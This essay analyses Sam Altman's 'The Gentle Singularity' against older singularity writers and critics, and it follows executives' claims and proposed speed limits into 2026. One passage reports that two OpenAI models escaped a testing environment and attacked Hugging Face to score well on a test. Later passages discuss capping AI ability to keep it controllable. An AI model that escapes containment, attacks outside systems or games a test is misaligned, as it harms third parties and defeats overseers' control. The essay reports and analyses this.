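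In January 2025 Altman posted a six-word story, "near the singularity; unclear which side" (Fox Business, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman rings in 2025 with cryptic, concerning tweet*, 2025). A month later he wrote in *Three Observations*, "The world will not change all at once; it never does." He expected people to spend 2025 mostly as they had spent 2024, falling in love and getting into fights online. In the longer run, though, he expected the future to arrive "in a way that is impossible to ignore", so he was not predicting a process that would always be hard to notice.

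The three observations are about the economics of AI. The first is that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources that go into it, so each step up takes a constant multiple of the resources the last one took. The second is that the price of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year, so a dollar buys twice as much AI about every three and a half months. According to the third, the social and economic value of a steady rise in intelligence is "super-exponential".

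The third observation matters most for the shape of the curve. For example, intelligence might rise by one unit a year, with the first unit doubling the value of AI, the second quadrupling it and the third multiplying it by eight. The doubling time would then fall from a year to six months, and then to four months. The value would stay finite but grow faster than any exponential. Altman concluded only that investors would have no reason to stop spending exponentially more, and did not discuss what it would be like to live with a shrinking doubling time.

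### Five claims and their older counterparts

In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman writes that humanity is past the event horizon, that "the takeoff has started", and that the result so far is much less weird than it seems it should be. He says that robots do not yet walk the streets and people still die of disease, but that AI systems are already smarter than people in many ways. He thinks living through the rest will probably feel "impressive but manageable".

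Vinge had already used the word "gentle" in 1998 to describe a takeoff in which humanity and its networks grow into a single intelligence. Altman's five main claims about how the singularity would look to people also have older counterparts.

| Altman's claim in 2025 | Earliest close counterpart | How the older version differs |
|---|---|---|
| The event horizon is behind us | Sullivan and Chislenko, 1998 | Sullivan meant writing, money, law and firms, and Chislenko meant a world that most people already could not explain |
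| Wonders become routine | Vinge, 1993 | Vinge was describing the years beforehand, and thought the event itself might still be a great surprise |
| The curve looks vertical ahead and flat behind | Broderick, 2001, for the view ahead, and Kelly, 2006, for both directions | Kelly concluded that the idea of a singularity was meaningless |
| The merge happens slowly | Vinge, 1993, on intelligence amplification | Vinge had hoped this route would be clearly safer, and was disappointed |
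| The change shows in retrospect | Kelly, 2006 | Kelly thought that nobody inside the change could perceive it |

Altman names none of these people in the essay, "The Merge" or "Three Observations", so the resemblances do not show that he borrowed from them. He knew in 2017 that the singularity was an older idea. Phrases such as "event horizon" and "takeoff" had been in use for decades, and he could have picked them up almost anywhere. The only borrowing that is easy to document is from his own earlier essays, which contain both the slow merge and the world that doesn't change all at once.

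Altman supports his claim that the event horizon is behind us by saying that the scientific insights behind systems such as GPT-4 were the least likely part of the work and will take people very far. That is a reason to expect more progress, but it does not show that nobody could turn back, which is what crossing an event horizon means. His six-word story was closer to the physics, because a traveller may be unable to tell which side of the horizon she is on. Five months later he said we had crossed it, without explaining what had settled the question.

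Altman supports the claim about wonders with examples. People are amazed that AI can write a beautiful paragraph, and very soon they wonder when it will write a beautiful novel. They go from admiring a small program to asking when AI will create a whole company. In these examples people raise their expectations rather than lose interest. Altman predicts that expectations will rise as quickly as abilities, but he gives no evidence that expectations could keep pace if abilities rose faster every year.

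He also writes that wonders become "table stakes", the minimum a player must put down to stay in the game. An office worker may find an AI tool unremarkable and still lose her job if she cannot use it.

Altman explains the merge less in this essay than in his 2017 one. He predicts that some people will probably decide to "plug in" to computers through brain interfaces, and that many others will choose to live much as they do now. He does not discuss how the second group would keep up with the first, which had worried both Vinge and More.

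Altman predicts that people will look back in a few decades and find that gradual changes "amounted to something big". This is a much weaker claim than Kelly's, which is that the shift is invisible from within. Altman thinks people can see each change as it comes and will be surprised only by the total. His announcement that the shift has begun is also hard to reconcile with Kelly's view.

He also gives two answers about whether life will seem normal. He writes that in the most important ways the 2030s may not be wildly different, because people will still love their families and swim in lakes. In the next paragraph he writes that the 2030s are likely to be "wildly different from any time that has come before". Both could be true if the first statement is about private life and the second is about science and the economy. But he also expects whole classes of jobs to disappear in the meantime,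 and losing a job usually affects a person's private life.

### One smooth curve, or a decade in a month

Altman's best-known sentence about the singularity is that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards, but it's one smooth curve". This is true of exponential curves, as Winston's charts showed.

But elsewhere in the essay he says that AI helps researchers do AI research faster, and he imagines them doing "a decade's worth of research in a year, or a month". Suppose that at the ordinary pace some measure of progress doubles every year, so that a decade multiplies it by 1,024. People looking back one year then see half of what they have now. If researchers fit the decade into a year, the measure doubles about every five weeks, and people looking back one year see about a thousandth of what they have now. If researchers fit it into a month, the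 measure doubles about every three days, and people looking back one year see practically nothing. As research speeds up, the past looks flatter and the future steeper, so the curve does not always look the same.

Altman seems to know this, because he writes that the rate of progress would then "obviously be quite different". He uses the same words about the possibility that, once people have made the first million humanoid robots the old-fashioned way, those robots could run the mines, trucks and factories that make more.

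This loop is less of a problem for him than the one in research. If a million robots can double their number every year, there will be about a billion after ten years, but the doubling time will still be one year. The growth rate changes once, when the robots take over from the old factories, much as it did when Hanson's industrial mode took over from farming. The doubling time would keep shrinking only if the robots also kept finding quicker ways to build themselves.

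The essay could be made consistent in two ways. One is to suppose that discoveries get harder, as Hanson argued in 1998, so that researchers must work ever faster just to keep the doubling time constant. Progress would then follow a single exponential curve, and AI would sustain it. But Altman would have to give up his claims that progress will become quite different and that people might colonise space a year after solving high-energy physics.

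The other way is to take "smooth" to mean only continuous. A curve whose doubling time shrinks has no jump either, and it too looks steep ahead and flat behind. This reading is probably closer to what he believes, but it weakens his best evidence. He asks readers to remember 2020, when something close to AGI by 2025 would have sounded crazy, and to compare that with how the five years actually felt. Many readers will agree that the years felt less dramatic than the forecast would have sounded. But if the doubling time is shrinking, the next five years will contain more doublings than the last five did, so readers cannot infer from the calm of the last five years that the next five will be calm.

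He also never says what his curve measures. *The Week*'s round-up of opinion, *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, quotes Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, two professors at the University of Sydney, who think there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing". AI is vastly better than people at some tasks and hopeless at others that any child can do. If they are right, there are many curves, and some may be nearly vertical while others have barely risen. How smooth the singularity seemed to a person would then depend on which curves mattered to their work and health.

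Fortune (2025) took the title to mean that Altman was siding with those who expect a slow, or at least slowish, takeoff. The title does suggest that, but Altman gives no figures that would show whether the singularity he describes meets Christiano's test for a slow takeoff.

### Two critics

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through the essay passage by passage in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*. He was not surprised that life in 2025 seemed fairly normal, because people had not yet built superintelligence, and he wrote that the world starts to look weird when something is built, not when people are close to building it. If the takeoff had started, he thought the disruption was still to come.

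Mowshowitz also denied that most people were used to the AI they already had. He asked whom Altman meant by "us", since the claim seemed plainly false of Americans in general. Even Mowshowitz, who writes about AI constantly, had not found time to work out everything the latest models could do. He thought people mostly ignore new abilities because they are busy, and then tell themselves they have adapted. If people have ignored AI rather than got used to it, the shock may still be to come, for example when a competitor starts using it.

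Mowshowitz was also unimpressed by Altman's examples of continuity. He argued that people loved their families and swam in lakes in 1000 BC, and plausibly a hundred thousand years ago, so predicting that they will do so in the 2030s only means predicting that they will be alive. When Altman remarked that people can adapt to almost anything, Mowshowitz replied that nobody adapts to a decapitation, and that people cannot adapt enough to compete with something sufficiently more capable than they are.

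Mowshowitz used the history of chess to discuss the merge between people and machines. After computers began beating people, a person and a computer playing together could still beat a computer alone for a brief period, but then the person added nothing. Vinge had suggested letting such teams into tournaments in 1993, when they looked promising. Mowshowitz thought the same was happening in medical diagnosis. Partnerships may last longer in the many jobs that lack the fixed rules and clear winner of chess, but his example is a good reason to doubt that joining a machine is a stable way to keep up with it.

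Mowshowitz had no idea why Altman expected living through the singularity to feel manageable. He wrote that it would rush past and leave people nothing to manage. He quoted Daniel Faggella, who predicted that it would hit hard enough to take the skin off people's bones. When others kept answering Faggella that nothing of the kind had happened yet, Mowshowitz pointed out that this has no bearing on how hard the singularity will hit when it comes.

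James Pethokoukis, whose newsletter argues for faster economic growth, was more sympathetic. In *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, he said that important technologies usually take a while to move from the laboratory to the market and affect productivity, so he was inclined to believe in the "gentle" part, but he doubted the short timetable. Company bosses were predicting rapid change and investors were putting in large sums, but he saw no sign of such change in broad economic data, in how many businesses used AI, or in financial and prediction markets.

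Pethokoukis also read Altman's essay as an attempt to persuade, an effort to "normalize the supernormal". Dario Amodei, head of the rival company Anthropic, had been warning that AI might push unemployment to 20 per cent. A Pew Research Center survey had found that 17 per cent of Americans viewed AI positively, compared with 56 per cent of experts. Pethokoukis thought Altman made radical change seem easier to accept, and resistance seem pointless, by presenting superintelligence as inevitable but incremental.

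Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) makes a cruder version of the same complaint, that Altman sees no real downsides because people get used to things. This is unfair, since Altman expects whole classes of jobs to disappear and mentions serious safety problems in his essay. Pethokoukis's version is harder to dismiss, because a motive to reassure people is a reason to want evidence from somebody else, even though it doesn't make the reassurance false.

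### What Altman could answer

The essay ends with a wish, "May we scale smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully through superintelligence." The wish follows a short plan whose first step is to solve the alignment problem, which means guaranteeing that AI systems act on what people really want over the long term. Mowshowitz took the line to mean that there was nothing to see here, but Altman could reply that the singularity will be gentle if people solve alignment and rough if they fail.

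That would meet many of Mowshowitz's objections, which are about whether people survive and stay in charge rather than the shape of the curve. It would also make the forecast more like a goal. Mowshowitz complained that the plan to solve alignment was to "solve alignment", and readers can't learn from the essay how likely a gentle singularity is.

A better reply would use the delays that Pethokoukis mentioned and More described in 1998. Even if AI laboratories advanced quickly, hospitals, courts and building firms would still have to reorganise their work, and most people meet new technology through such places. Altman also wrote that scientists already reported being two or three times as productive with AI. In an exchange that Mowshowitz quotes, Hanson asked why their wages had not risen as much. Mowshowitz put the same question to one of OpenAI's models, which answered that contracts are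 slow to change and wages can lag a technical shock by years.

Daily life could therefore stay fairly ordinary for some time whatever the shape of the curve, and Altman would not need an exponential to explain it. But if the robots he describes ran the whole supply chain, much of the delay would disappear. More had made an exception for much the same case when he wrote about nanotechnology.

### "This is the moment"

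On a podcast released on 25 July 2026, Altman said, "We are now, like, in the singularity", and "This is the moment" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). In 2017 he had suggested that people had stopped using the word "singularity" because it implies a single moment. According to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), he described the present as the moment he and his colleagues used to talk about over lunch "in a very not-serious way". He said he had been waiting for it all his life and expected it to be hugely positive.

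The announcement came days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed testing environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face, to do well on a test. Brian Jackson, a research director at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the incident was not a singularity. The models had crossed a boundary, he said, but they were still pursuing a task that people had set them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down. He was looking for AI that could set its own goals and sustain itself.

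Quiroz-Gutierrez contrasts Altman's gradual singularity with Kurzweil's, which he describes as an unmistakable break, but Kurzweil insisted that the curve has no rupture and that only unenhanced people would see one. Quiroz-Gutierrez is right, though, that if a singularity begins while daily life still seems normal, people can treat almost any new ability as a sign of it.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, complained that the executives never define what they are announcing, and he called "The Gentle Singularity" self-contradictory. He tried several definitions himself and argued that none had been met. Technology was not beyond human control, because people could still switch the machines off, though they mostly chose not to, out of greed. Humans had clearly not merged with computers. He did not think the future had become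 impossible to foresee, and no machine was yet as far beyond people as the one I. J. Good described.

Marcus's tests are useful because a person who says "we are in the singularity" could be making any of those claims. They damage Altman's position less than they seem to, because he thinks people enter a singularity long before it transforms everything, and so he would expect most of the tests to fail at first. But he then needs some other test that could show he was wrong, and he hasn't offered one.

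### How other executives describe it

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now competes with it, wrote in the summer of 2026, "AI is already superhuman at many things. We are in the Singularity", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). Being superhuman at many things isn't enough to support that conclusion, since pocket calculators have been superhuman at arithmetic for decades. It matters more whether those things include improving AI. Musk has also spoken of "the very early stages of the singularity", according to The Nation. That suggests a process with later stages to come, but he doesn't say there whether people could follow it or would find it ordinary.

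Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, has said that people are "standing in the foothills of the singularity". Foothills rise gradually, so the image fits a continuous curve, but it also implies that progress will become much steeper than anything so far. On an exponential curve every generation is in the foothills, so the remark is informative about the present only if Hassabis means something more specific. The image is also the opposite of Vinge's wall, because a person in the foothills can usually see where the climb leads.

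In July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in a short letter called "Personal Superintelligence" that Meta had begun to see glimpses of its AI systems improving themselves, and that the improvement was slow for now but undeniable. "For now" suggests that the improvement will speed up. But people would see slow self-improvement both at the start of a runaway process and in a process that was going to stall because each gain led to a smaller one.

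Axios reports that Amodei prefers the phrase "the AI exponential" to "singularity". Anthropic says that its AI model, Claude, already helps to build more powerful AI and could soon automate nearly all AI research and engineering. If that made research faster and faster, growth would no longer be exponential, and Amodei would have the same difficulty as Altman. But he may be using "exponential" as most people do, to mean very fast growth.

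None of these executives denies that the curve is continuous. Any disagreement they have with Altman is over whether people can cope with it. Altman had written that society is resilient and adapts quickly, but Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Google's chief technology officer for technology and society, wrote in August 2026 that democracies, economies and legal systems "weren't built to absorb AI at the rate it's advancing". Axios points out that even a rapid intelligence explosion inside the laboratories could take far longer to transform daily life, so ordinary people might have more time to adapt than the laboratories do.

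### Speed limits

On 30 November 2026, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release, Amodei and Altman each published an essay asking for limits. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Amodei called for a "speed limit" on AI development, chiefly because AI might soon be able to build more powerful versions of itself without human involvement. Anthropic was postponing the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its security and alignment. It would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones.

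A fixed two-week wait between generations of machines would prevent growth from reaching infinity at a definite date. Even if each generation took half as long to design as the one before, there could be at most 26 in a year, so infinitely many could no longer fit into a couple of years. Growth could still be very fast, since 26 generations that each doubled in ability would multiply it by 67 million. The rule also binds only one company, and people there could go on improving a model in other ways while they waited.

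In an essay with Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, Altman proposed limiting how smart superintelligence may become relative to people, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Society could raise the limit as safety measures proved effective and human abilities grew. Altman explained on X that "AI systems vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control."

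Altman's proposal is close to Vinge's condition that people can follow a singularity only if they keep pace with it, but Altman would slow the machines down instead of relying on people to speed up. If the limit were ten times human ability, machines that had reached it could improve only as fast as people did, unless society agreed to raise it. Someone would also have to measure the gap between machine and human ability. OpenAI suggests starting with perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. The other tests would matter because a model might predict text better than any person and still be worse than people at many other tasks.

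The proposal fits badly with the claim that humanity is past the event horizon. So does OpenAI's statement that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, at a "real competitive cost". The company also says it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control over the future. In 2017, Altman wrote that the process "probably cannot be stopped".

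Altman's use of the idea that people and AI evolve together has changed in a similar way. In "The Merge" he described it as something that happened to people as AI affected and "infected" them. In 2023 and early 2025 he presented it as a benefit of releasing products early. In August 2026 he told an interviewer that "society and the model will evolve together", meaning that people should decide the direction, as SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) explains.

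Altman no longer treats gradual change as safe in itself. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that he and Brockman strongly disagree with handing control to AI gradually. Such a handover could be smooth, with each step small and easy to understand and life comfortable throughout. "I don't want to be a Labrador", Altman said. A well-kept Labrador has a pleasant and fairly predictable life, but somebody else makes the decisions. Vinge imagined a similar arrangement in 1993 for people who chose to remain unaltered, and counted it among the best outcomes.

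Altman added that it would be very bad if the world and the AI companies treated the next four years as they had treated the last four. This suggests that he no longer expects people to manage the singularity simply by getting used to it. He was talking about how people should behave, though, so he did not withdraw his forecast that it will feel manageable.

The next day he told an Amazon conference that progress had accelerated sharply during 2026 and that he expected it to accelerate again in 2027. By the end of 2027, he said, what people expect AI to do "will just have totally changed", as Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026) reports. He was predicting that change within thirteen months. In "The Gentle Singularity", his example of a change that had seemed incredible in advance and ordinary in practice had taken five years.
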